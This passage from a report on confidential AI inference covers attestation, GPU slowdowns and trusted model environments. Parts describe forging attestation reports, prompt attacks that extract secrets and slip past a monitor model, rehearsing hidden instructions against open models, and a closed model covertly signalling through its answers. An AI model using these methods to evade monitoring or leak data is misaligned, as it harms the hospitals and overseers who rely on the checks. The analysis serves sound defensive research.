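It also trusts the people who wrote and reviewed the software in the virtual machine. A measurement identifies a program without showing what it does. If the approved program copies every record to another server, the attestation will still be valid. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. This is easiest when anyone can compile the source and get an identical file, but Gloria Z notes that most software isn't built this way. Settings that are missing from the measurement can also change how a program behaves. By Gloria Z's account, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such settings in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service.

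For the quality of the medical advice, the hospital still depends on the evaluator, just as it would with a cryptographic proof.

### Measured slowdowns

Protection barely slows the arithmetic, but it does slow commands and data travelling between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell graphics processor, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Sending the processor one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In their test with eight simultaneous requests, the serving program vLLM issued about 185 commands for each round of new tokens. The delays added 2.3 milliseconds to each round, lengthening it from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and cutting the server's speed by a third. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this loss.

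NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings in its published table reach that figure. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured losses of 4–8% on the H100, from the generation before Blackwell, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the protected speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, which the other studies use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The reported figures are the useful ones for buying hardware, because a provider that loses 15.0% of its speed needs 17.7% more processors to make up for it.

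| Source | Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1.2% median, 6.5% worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
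| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| NVIDIA | B300s, Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low figures, though they published the high ones too. Their results suggest that serving software accounts for much of the spread. Wang and colleagues did not record what the processor was waiting for, so it is unclear whether the same patches would have helped them. They also ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks startup software, and do not claim that their setup was fully secure.

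An average performance loss can hide much longer waits under heavy load. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the protected server reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one kept improving up to about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first word was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. They call this gap an anomaly because only the protected server was full, but a hospital's users would notice the delay. They suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity.

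The measurement closest to the hospital's requests used prompts and replies of 512 tokens each on eight B200s. It showed a performance loss of 7.4%, an overhead factor of roughly 1.08. This was a single run, with an error of about two percentage points.

### Models that span many processors

NVIDIA's protection covers up to eight graphics processors by encrypting the links between them. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, which is enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight but not at two.

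Within the group of eight, the loss depends on how much data the processors exchange. Asad and Grunseid cut it from about 3% to 1.5% by running the same model on four processors, which kept 94% of the speed of eight. The loss is larger for short replies because the processors exchange the most data while processing the prompt. Training steps took 11–13% longer, and 24% longer in one 8-bit setup. Developers are unlikely to accept such a slowdown for a large training run unless someone requires it.

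There is little evidence for systems with more than eight processors. In confidential mode, a network card can't write directly to a graphics processor's memory, so data must pass through both machines' main processors over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. This is a particular problem for services that read prompts on one group of machines and write replies on another. Asad and Grunseid expect such services to be harder to protect but did not measure them, so the low single-digit losses may not hold for the largest services. A new standard for attaching devices securely could let data bypass the main processors, but the platform they tested doesn't support it yet.

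### What the attacks established

Intel's SGX protects a single application, while its TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. All three encrypt memory, so someone who taps the memory module should see only scrambled data. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel weakened this encryption when it moved the technology from personal computers to servers, so that it could cover a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes. The server versions can't reliably detect altered or outdated memory, as the older design could.

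Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory, came a few weeks before TEE.fail, which according to The Hacker News (2025) was the first such attack on current DDR5 memory. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, while an earlier study had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues reduced the cost of the parts to $159, not counting labour and research (*DDRop*).

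| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Equipment | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA's attestation | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | None | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Outside their threat models |

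TEE.fail extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. DDRop went further on TDX and gave the attacker control over protected memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that reading another customer's memory and switching a victim's machine into debug mode worked only in TDX's default setting. Forging an attestation also worked in the stricter setting. DDRop had a more limited effect on AMD's chips.

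Fabricked is a software-only attack. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another such attack, which extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A host could carry out attacks like these remotely. AMD could fix Fabricked with new firmware, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in its current chips. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch can stop DDRop.

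The vendors' position is reasonable when a large cloud company owns the server, guards it well and has nothing to gain from cheating the hospital. It is much weaker when the provider owns the server, because the provider has both a motive to cheat and physical control of the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, people who tamper with hardware during delivery, and governments that compel access. A cost of $159 will not deter any of them, so the hospital has to rely on the risk of someone involved revealing the attack.

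Some blockchain services that depend on TEEs have responded by checking that a chip sits in a known cloud data centre, or by accepting only chips on an approved list. This probably works, but it means trusting a host again. AMD has announced chips with a built-in layer of sensors that detects physical attacks, though it cautions that this does not make them tamper-proof. The chips are meant for uses such as defence systems and network equipment and are not server processors. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* says samples won't be available until the second half of 2027.

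### Why a forged report passes the check

The hospital's software uses a public key to check that the matching secret key signed the report. The result doesn't depend on where the report was signed. A provider with a stolen key could therefore write a report containing the approved measurement and the hospital's random number, then sign it on a laptop. The certificates would also be genuine, because Intel certified that key.

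Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads with no protection while passing both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation, using an NVIDIA report from a different computer. A key stolen from one machine can sign reports for any number of others until the vendor learns of the theft and revokes the key. With DDRop, an attacker can produce a false report without stealing a key by changing the measurement before the genuine chip signs it.

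The hospital can receive an accurate report and still be wrong about which machine it is talking to. In July 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues showed that an attacker can let a customer verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. Tying the encryption key to the report, as in the hospital's request, is meant to prevent this, but none of the seven methods the researchers tested stopped the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.

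### Services in use

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the startup Tinfoil all offer AI services based on attestation. Gloria Z describes a common pattern in their designs, in which the user's device checks the server's attestation before sending any data, and the company publishes material that lets outsiders inspect the software. A public log of approved software makes it difficult to give one user a secretly altered version.

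Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. It publishes the software images its servers run, lets researchers run that software in a virtual machine on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Researchers can look for leaks in the same software that handles users' requests, although Apple has released the source code of only some components. They can't examine the servers' chips in the same way. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service, so a user who suspects Apple has no independent party to rely on for the hardware.

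Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI processors. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and found weaknesses in the attestation software and a timing leak that could, under some conditions, reveal who had sent a request. WhatsApp's service, which Trail of Bits audited, is also one of the systems affected by the diversion attack. Outsiders have checked these systems and found faults, but a paid review covers only one version of a system, and the company can change the software soon afterwards.

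These services are designed mainly to show that the company can't read its users' data. The hospital would also need the published log to identify the exact weights its evaluator had approved.

### Standards for weights and records

A provider might let the hospital run the model on the hospital's own machines if it could be sure the hospital wouldn't copy the weights. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest for this purpose. The model's developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions for their use. A key server releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation meets those conditions, and the developer can withdraw access later.

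OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. But the public demonstration runs in an ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The standard also provides no way to distinguish a legitimate signing key from a stolen one, which OPAQUE acknowledges. This matters more here than in the hospital's original arrangement, because the customer now has the machine in its own building and could use a physical attack to take the weights.

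Vendors produce attestation evidence in different formats, which auditors find hard to compare. According to OPAQUE's August announcement (OPAQUE, 2026), its other standard, TRACE, combines existing standards into one signed record of what software ran, which policies applied, what class of data was involved and which tools an AI agent used. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among the founding collaborators, and the Linux Foundation will govern the standard. OPAQUE reports 135,000 downloads of the software library in ten weeks, but downloads don't show that any auditor has relied on a record. TRACE would save the hospital's auditor work, but the reliability of each record would still depend on the hardware key that signed it.

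### What it costs to prove the software correct

A mathematical proof that the virtual machine's software meets its specification could replace some of the trust in its reviewers. The usual benchmark is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. Its proof took around 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took 11, or about 20 including the tools and basic research. Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take about six person-years the next time.

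At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, 11 person-years cost $2.2 million. Spread over one year's requests, that is $2.20 per request for the hospital alone, or about a fifth of a cent per request for a provider with a billion requests.

A confidential AI server contains much more code than seL4. Gloria Z notes that it needs a full kernel just to run the graphics processor's driver. If the kernel and driver totaled a million lines, proving them correct at seL4's rate of effort per line would take about 1,260 person-years and cost roughly $250 million.

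AI can reduce this cost because language models can now write many of the proof steps. Their mistakes do little harm because the proof checker rejects them. If we assume that AI reduces the labour tenfold, verifying a million lines would cost about $25 million, and verifying a kernel the size of seL4 would cost about $220,000. People would still have to write the specification, which for a system that handles patient records would have to cover every way that data could leave. For now, it is cheaper to keep the trusted part small and verify only the code that handles keys and controls what leaves the machine.

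Even a complete proof of the software would not stop the hardware attacks. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as documented, and DDRop does not depend on a bug in the victim's software.

### Why rival states may never share a chip

A state that had to prove it complied with an AI treaty would own the machines, control the building and have years to prepare. Its obvious options would include the physical attacks that vendors exclude from their guarantees. It might also have influence over a chip company. Gloria Z concludes that a state is unlikely to accept a system that depends entirely on vendors in a rival country. A vendor in a neutral country would face pressure from both sides.

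Publishing the chip's design, as projects such as OpenTitan already do for security chips, would let both states read it but wouldn't show that the factory followed it. Destroying some chips to inspect them doesn't prove that the ones left in service are identical. The states would also have to agree on who creates and guards the signing keys.

Attestation would also leave part of the machine unaccounted for, because it shows what runs in one virtual machine but not what else the same chip is doing. Gloria Z considers a data centre that has 10,000 processors, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part would perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total, a limit in one proposed treaty, in less than four months.

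In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest combining simple, single-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their proposal avoids having to trust a full AI processor, though both sides would still have to examine any equipment they shared. Cankaya's design would keep that equipment to a minimum.

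## Prototypes that seal a language model in the box

Trusted hardware can show two parties who distrust each other which program is handling their data, and that program can be a language model. Shumailov and colleagues proposed such a trusted model environment in January 2025 for cases where people would otherwise have to confide in a lawyer or a mutual acquaintance. Developers built two working versions in 2026, but neither is ready to handle hospital records.

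### Three conditions

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must be stateless, meaning it retains nothing between runs, because otherwise it could reveal one user's secret to another. The flow of information must be explicit, which means that the parties fix what may go in and come out, and that each can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be trustworthy and able to do the task to everyone's satisfaction.

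For example, they imagine a model built permanently into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each run to wipe its memory. The chip can output only a number from 1 to 10. Because the chip could run nothing but that model, the parties would have to trust much less than with a general-purpose processor. Hardware in 2025 was well short of this. According to Shumailov and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 had no mechanism to ensure that it kept no data between jobs, so an operator had to isolate it and switch it off after each one.

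Better hardware could make a model stateless and limit what information leaves it, but it could not make the model's answers reliable. Shumailov and colleagues assume someone has already vetted the model for backdoors. In some settings, however, no efficient test can find them.

### Where cryptography is still the better choice

Cryptographic protocols first translate a task into a circuit, a fixed network of elementary operations, and they use more resources as the circuit gets larger. A language model doesn't need a circuit for the task.

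| | Trusted model environment | Secure multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | Loosely defined tasks on private data | An exact function of several parties' data | One party convincing others of a fact |
| Guarantee depends on | The model's ability and trustworthiness | Mathematical assumptions, or parties that don't collude | Soundness and zero knowledge |
| Computing cost | One run of the model | Grows with the circuit | Grows with the circuit |

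Suppose two companies want to know how many of five age groups they both sell to, without naming the groups. Each writes a list such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a 1 for each group it sells to. A circuit can compare the lists and count the places where both have a 1 in a handful of operations. One company scrambles the circuit together with its own list, and the other evaluates the scrambled version without seeing its contents. Shumailov and colleagues accept that cryptography probably takes less computation than running a model for small, structured tasks like this one. As the companies add finer age groups or other attributes, the circuit grows, while the computation the model needs hardly changes. Shumailov and colleagues also propose using a model to decide whether two research groups' unpublished projects compete, a task for which nobody has a circuit.

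They also tested Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small Google model, on a task with exact answers. A three-colouring of a network gives each point one of three colours, and it is valid if no line joins two points of the same colour. They showed the model a thousand random networks with proposed colourings and asked whether each colouring was valid. It was right 35% of the time. It accepted only 14% of the valid colourings, though 83% of the colourings it accepted were valid. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the colourings were valid, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about twice as often.

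The test may understate that model's ability, because the prompt numbered the colours from 1 to 3 and then gave an example numbered from 0 to 2. Current models are also far stronger. The tested model wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. For anything exact, it therefore makes sense to have the model write a program, let both sides inspect it, and run it in the sealed machine.

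Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees are only heuristic for inexact tasks. They consider this partly unavoidable, because a request in ordinary language may not correspond to any precise function about which something could be proved. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier liked the idea but called it "still mostly science fiction today".

### The first full implementation

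Eighteen months later, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reported a working system built for three tasks.

In the simplest task, one party holds a confidential document and others ask questions about it. The document might describe a smoker with chest pain, and someone might ask whether the symptoms fit stable angina. The questioner should get the answer but none of the details the owner has marked as sensitive.

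Another task is to find what several private collections have in common. In Duddu and He's example, one party's drug list contains warfarin and aspirin, a second's clopidogrel and naproxen, and a third's heparin and diclofenac. The parties ask which classes of drug with a bleeding risk they all prescribe, and the expected answer is "Anticoagulants and NSAIDs". That answer is debatable, because doctors usually class clopidogrel as an antiplatelet drug, so the second party arguably prescribes no anticoagulant. The questions this technology is for typically have debatable answers.

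The last task is searching a private database. The machine's owner is a threat here even if it can't decrypt anything, because it may see which records the program reads. If a cancer specialist's question always leads to the same patient's record, the owner learns something about that patient.

Running a model in a TEE was not enough for any of these tasks. When Duddu and He attacked three unmodified models with prompts designed to extract secrets, between 49% and 100% of the replies contained sensitive items word for word. They therefore added two defences.

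They began by retraining the models with a method called latent adversarial training. At each step, a search disturbs the model's internal activations in whatever way makes a leak most likely, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model withholds the secret anyway. In simplified form, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[max<sub>‖δ‖≤ε</sub> −log(1 − P<sub>θ</sub>(leak | *h* + δ))] + β KL(P<sub>θ</sub>, P<sub>0</sub>).

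Here *h* stands for the activations and δ for the disturbance, whose size can't exceed ε. The first term is large when the worst disturbance makes a leak likely. In the second term, KL measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of the original model, P<sub>0</sub>, and β sets the term's weight. Without the second term, the model could learn to avoid leaks by never giving a useful reply.

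Their other defence uses a separate model, Qwen3-8B, to check every reply for leaks, including paraphrased ones. If it finds none, the system releases the reply unchanged. Otherwise, Qwen3-8B rewrites the reply to remove the secret and keep the answer. If Qwen3-8B's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the reply as a leak.

Duddu and He also stopped two indirect leaks. The time a model takes reveals the length of its answer, so their model always generates a fixed number of tokens and discards the padding. It also reads every record in the database in the same order for every query and makes a short note on each, so the host can't tell which ones were relevant. An observer who guessed a relevant record from the access pattern was right 63% of the time with ordinary search and 5% of the time with this method.

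Six kinds of attestation document the process. They cover the model's weights, each party's input, the reply, the monitor's verdict, any rewriting and the complete pass through the database. Each signature after the first two includes earlier ones where they are relevant. For a reply *y* to a prompt π, for example, the hardware signs

H(π, σ<sub>in</sub>, σ<sub>M</sub>, *y*),

where σ<sub>in</sub> and σ<sub>M</sub> are the signed records of the inputs and the model. Nobody can later swap the model or an input without invalidating the signature on the reply. A party can also confirm that the monitor approved the reply, though the signature is no evidence that the monitor was right.

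### How much still leaks

The table gives the range across the three models, which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leak rates count both literal and paraphrased disclosures.

| Task | Accuracy, bare model | Accuracy, full system | Leaks under attack, bare model | Leaks under attack, full system | Leaks from indirect questions, full system |
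|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% | 2–5% |
| Comparing collections | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% | 3–4% |
| Searching a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% | 1–5% |

The defences reduced accuracy only slightly, except when Google's gemma-2-9b compared collections, where its accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Scores on unrelated general-knowledge questions dropped by at most 5.3 percentage points. Retraining alone sometimes increased leaks. Indirect questions made gemma-2-9b reveal database secrets 61% of the time before retraining and 89% after. Adding the output check reduced the rate to 5%.

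Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible. In cryptography, that word means a chance too small to matter over any realistic number of attempts, and a 5% success rate is far too high to qualify. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one leak after 59 tries.

The true rate is probably higher, because Duddu and He used software called Presidio to identify sensitive items, and they acknowledge that any item it missed was neither protected nor counted. Presidio looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, but not diagnoses, so a reply disclosing that a patient had HIV could have counted as containing nothing sensitive. Duddu and He also removed every question whose correct answer overlapped with a sensitive item, although usefulness and secrecy conflict most in those cases.

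The measurement of paraphrased leaks is also weak because Qwen3-8B both judged the leaks and served as the monitor. It comes from a different maker than the models under test, which avoids one bias, but it will probably miss the same hints as judge that it misses as monitor. For comparing collections, the rates for literal leaks and for all leaks are identical in every case, so the judge found no leaks beyond those a simple text search had already caught, either because there were none or because it missed them.

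Duddu and He then let the attacker optimise its questions against the whole system, including the monitor. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at most 5% of attempts produced a leak that the monitor missed, but in the ninth, 30% did. The 30% result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the system can resist such an adversary.

The prototypes' threat model excludes attacks on the hardware. It assumes that the TEE is properly configured, that Intel and NVIDIA are trustworthy, and that any report signed with the vendors' keys is genuine, but researchers have forged such reports with $159 of equipment. A party that attacks the hardware can bypass both the retrained model and the monitor.

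### What the checks cost

The attestations add less than 0.2% to the running time, and hashing the weights takes about a minute at startup. The output check slows each answer far more. Without it, the same model in the same TEE answered in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. The monitor added 8.6 seconds to every answer, and rewriting a flagged answer added another 29.4 seconds. A clean answer therefore took about 4 to 5.5 times as long as it would have without the check, and a flagged one 13 to 21 times as long.

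Most of this comes from the monitor's reasoning. Each answer was fixed at 48 tokens, while the monitor could generate up to 1,536 before giving its verdict. The ratio would be lower for a larger model or longer answers, as long as the same small monitor remained adequate. Checking four answers together cut the time for monitoring and rewriting from about 60 seconds per answer to 16.

Hiding which record matters is practical only for small databases. At about two seconds a record, one pass through 100,000 patient files would take more than two days, though it can serve many questions at once. Duddu and He also consider larger databases prohibitive.

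### One case through the auditor in a box

Duddu and He's system releases free text and is meant to keep secrets out of it. *Auditor in a box* (2026), an open-source design, can instead limit the output to a single bit and includes a procedure for disputes.

Suppose the hospital's provider wants to watch for customers seeking help with biological weapons, but the hospital won't let the provider's staff read patient records. The usual solution is a zero-data-retention contract, under which the provider deletes each conversation. The provider can then screen only one request at a time, so it will miss a plan spread over several harmless-looking questions. The design instead lets the provider keep the conversations without being able to decrypt them.

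The two sides first negotiate a plan, a list of steps, each of which is either a short program or a prompt for a named open model. Here the plan allows only one question a week, which is whether any conversation seeks help with making a biological weapon. Both sides sign the plan. The sealed machine then creates a pair of keys and publishes one with its attestation. The provider encrypts every conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted copy. The other key never leaves the machine in readable form. This protects the stored copies, but the provider's server still handles the text while answering, so the hospital would want a TEE there too.

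At the end of the week, the provider submits its question. A model in the sealed machine checks it against the signed plan and would reject, for example, a question about patients' politics. The machine then decrypts the week's conversations, puts the question to the model, and passes the result to a short program that can output only "yes" or "no".

Suppose the answer is "yes" because a doctor asked how to treat anthrax. The hospital can appeal by correcting a small error in the data, such as a misspelling, and having the machine run the check again. It can also propose a second question, which both sides must accept, such as whether the flagged conversation was about treating a patient. Both appeals take place inside the machine, so the provider never reads the conversation. A public ledger records every appeal, so if a customer keeps editing its data until the flag disappears, the rejected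 attempts are on record.

*Auditor in a box* argues that when an alarm is false, evidence exists to refute it, and an innocent party has every reason to produce that evidence. The model can therefore err on the side of raising alarms. But the hospital sends about 19,000 requests a week and can't tell from a bare "yes" which one it has to explain. The plan would have to let the machine identify the request to the hospital privately, which would reveal nothing to the provider. Volume is a bigger problem, because if the model wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, the weekly answer will be "yes" about 85% of the time even if nobody misuses the service, and the hospital will be appealing almost every week. Appeals also wouldn't correct a mistaken "no", since nobody would file one.

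The machine can also check only the data that reaches it, so a provider could answer some requests through another system and never encrypt them for the auditor. *Auditor in a box* therefore recommends that a human evaluator with access to the whole company set up the checks, then return periodically to confirm that the checks are still connected to the real service and to look for new questions.

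The prototype runs example plans in a real TEE rented from Tinfoil. Its developers acknowledge that anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and read each side's data, that a restart may erase everything, and that no one with a motive to break the prototype has tried to.

### What one bit limits

An ordinary program enforces the one-bit limit, so the limit holds even if the model is malicious or a hidden instruction has taken control of it. After *n* runs, the provider has seen one of at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of answers, which gives it at most *n* bits of information. Twenty bits are enough to single out one patient in a million, so well-chosen questions, asked once a week, could do that in 20 weeks.

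The number of bits also doesn't measure how sensitive they are, since a single bit can reveal whether a particular senator has HIV. Only the plan's restriction on questions protects the senator, and when a language model enforces that restriction, the guarantee is much weaker than the one from the limit on output.

Other signals can exceed the limit unless the plan counts them. A run that can end in "yes", "no", a rejection or a crash has four possible outcomes, or two bits. When an appeal succeeds, a model in the sealed machine writes a few words for the public ledger, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Three words chosen freely from a vocabulary of a thousand can reveal about 30 bits, more than half a year of weekly answers would. A fixed list of permitted summaries would prevent most of this leakage. In the developers' own worked example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI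 company learns what share are about work. For 100 messages, that share can reveal almost seven bits.

Limits of this kind protect large secrets much better than small ones. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a controlled output channel for evaluators who need to study a model's internal computations. Developers refuse to expose these computations for fear of losing trade secrets. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains eight trillion bits, so an evaluator could receive a great many answers without obtaining a usable copy, but a single answer may be enough to reveal a patient's diagnosis.

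### A model that both sides can rehearse against

The parties still have to choose a model. Schneier's reason for trusting one is that each side can test it in its own laboratory as often as it likes. Such testing requires open weights, and in practice full attestation does too.

But a party can also use an identical copy of the model to prepare an attack. Hidden instructions rarely work reliably on the first attempt, so a dishonest customer can try millions of wordings in private and submit only one it knows will produce a "no". Shumailov and colleagues mention this as a reason open models may not be preferable, and *Auditor in a box* treats it as one of the main difficulties of the scheme.

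It suggests two remedies. The plan could name several models and have the machine pick one at random for each run, so that a reliable attack has to work on all of them. An attacker willing to take a chance could still use wording that deceives only two models out of five, which would succeed 40% of the time. Those odds deter an attacker only if the penalty for being caught is high. Alternatively, each side could install its own secret filter for hidden instructions. The other side can't test its attacks against a filter it has never seen, but it has to let unknown code read its data. The filter therefore needs a strict output limit of its own, because even the choice between blocking and passing a document can leak one bit of information.

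A closed model would make rehearsal much harder, but at least one side would have to trust the model without being able to check it. A dishonest maker could train it to send signals through its answers. Suppose the model is meant to look for illegal activity at an AI company, but its maker wants to know whether the company uses a particular training technique. The model could answer "yes" whenever it finds the technique. The company would win its appeal, but the maker would already know about the technique. The one-bit limit keeps such leaks small but doesn't prevent them.

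### Five models and one vote

One reader of the *Auditor in a box* proposal suggested using five closed models made by auditing companies in five countries and releasing only the majority's answer. A maker would then need two accomplices to send a signal, and an attacker would have to deceive three models that it couldn't study. This is a good defense against a single dishonest maker, provided the machine doesn't reveal the individual votes.

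A vote among models works well against mistakes only if the models make different ones. Simply Curious' *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* (2026), a blog post about a vote among models from four companies, gives the example of a crowd guessing an ox's weight. If flattering light makes everyone guess too high, averaging the guesses doesn't remove the error.

Suppose each of the five models is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

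10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9%.

If half of each model's errors come from cases that mislead all five, each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong in about 5.1% of cases, nearly six times as often as when the errors are independent. Adding more models can't push the rate below 5%.

Models from different companies plausibly share many errors because they learn from much of the same text. An attacker who plants misleading web pages may affect several of them at once. There is little direct evidence for this. OwnYourAI, a vendor, summarises a study that combined models ranging from the specialised FinBERT to GPT-4 to classify financial headlines. The combination did hardly better than the best single model because the models tended to make similar mistakes. In *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, elmerdata compares panels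 of models to a portfolio of nine shares that all fall together, and recommends counting independent mistakes instead of models. Neither source supports a numerical estimate for the auditing task.

Even models that make independent mistakes on ordinary documents could fail together under attack, because the attacker chooses the document. Duddu and He's results suggest this. Their monitor came from a different maker than the models it watched, and in ordinary tests it missed between 2% and 25% of leaks. In the worst case of the adaptive attack, 30% of all attempts both extracted a secret and got past the monitor, so the attack had apparently found wording that defeated both models. That attacker could practise on both the monitor and the model it watched. Closed models would make this harder, though an attacker might still rehearse on similar open models and hope the attack carries over.

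A vote therefore makes collusion harder and removes some ordinary errors. The parties would have to measure how many on their own task, with the actual models and a determined attacker.

### How reliable the auditor would have to be

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a more ambitious auditor. Two organisations contract an AI to answer specified questions about one of them. The AI reviews all of that organisation's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and sends a report to both sides. The operators then delete the data from the AI's servers. Later versions might run on hardware that neither side has to take on trust, and might send robots to visit offices and interview staff.

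Forethought also warns that confidential tools for cooperation could help companies fix prices or help people plan a coup. A machine that hides patient records from a provider would hide a cartel's agreement from a regulator just as well.

In the piece, Forethought orders six technologies roughly by how achievable they are, with confidential monitoring last, and judges that the really useful versions may need very high reliability of certain types. For example, the hospital has a million conversations a year, so keeping false alarms below one a year requires a false-alarm rate under one in a million. Confirming that rate takes about three million tests without a false alarm. Duddu and He's monitor raised between 0 and 19 false alarms on test sets of 200 records. Even zero false alarms in 200 records shows only that the rate is probably below about 1.5%, which would still allow up to 15,000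 false alarms a year at the hospital.

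## What conventional assurance delivers and costs

Relying parties such as the hospital will depend mostly on people (lawyers, certifiers, auditors, hosts and inspectors) until a sealed model can screen a million conversations without thousands of false alarms. The hospital usually can't check these people's work itself, so it has to trust them instead of the provider.

### Contracts and certificates

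A provider can promise all six guarantees in a contract. The hospital's contract could identify the approved weights by their commitment, list the settings, forbid the provider to keep patient records and set a penalty for each breach. If a lawyer spent 40 hours on it at an assumed $400 an hour, it would cost $16,000, or 1.6 cents a request in the first year. More requests would not raise the $16,000 total.

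A contract doesn't produce evidence, so the penalty has to be combined with a way to detect breaches. The penalty also can't repair every kind of harm, since money doesn't make leaked records private again.

With certification, a specialist does the checking and many customers share the cost. Cloud companies already pay auditors to report on their security controls using a published list called the Trust Services Criteria. Such a report could give the hospital some confidence that the provider limits which employees can read patient records. Certifying what a model can do is much harder. According to an opinion piece in The State of AI, no organisation accredits assessors of AI capabilities, and the assessors have no agreed method to certify against.

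Certificates also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a provider can change a system's risks without altering the weights, for example by adding a tool, loosening a filter or sending some users to a different model. A finding that was accurate on the day of the audit may mislead people within days or weeks. They also warn that an auditor may examine a company's safest product while a riskier version runs elsewhere, so the hospital has to check that the certificate covers the service it buys.

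### Moving the model out of the provider's hands

A provider that won't give the hospital its weights might give them to a neutral host that both sides trust. The host runs the approved model, and the provider sees neither the records nor the replies. If the host is honest and competent, the hospital gets identity, integrity, confidentiality and a limit on what goes back to the provider, without slowing the model down. But the host needs its own processors and security staff, and it holds both the provider's weights and the hospital's records.

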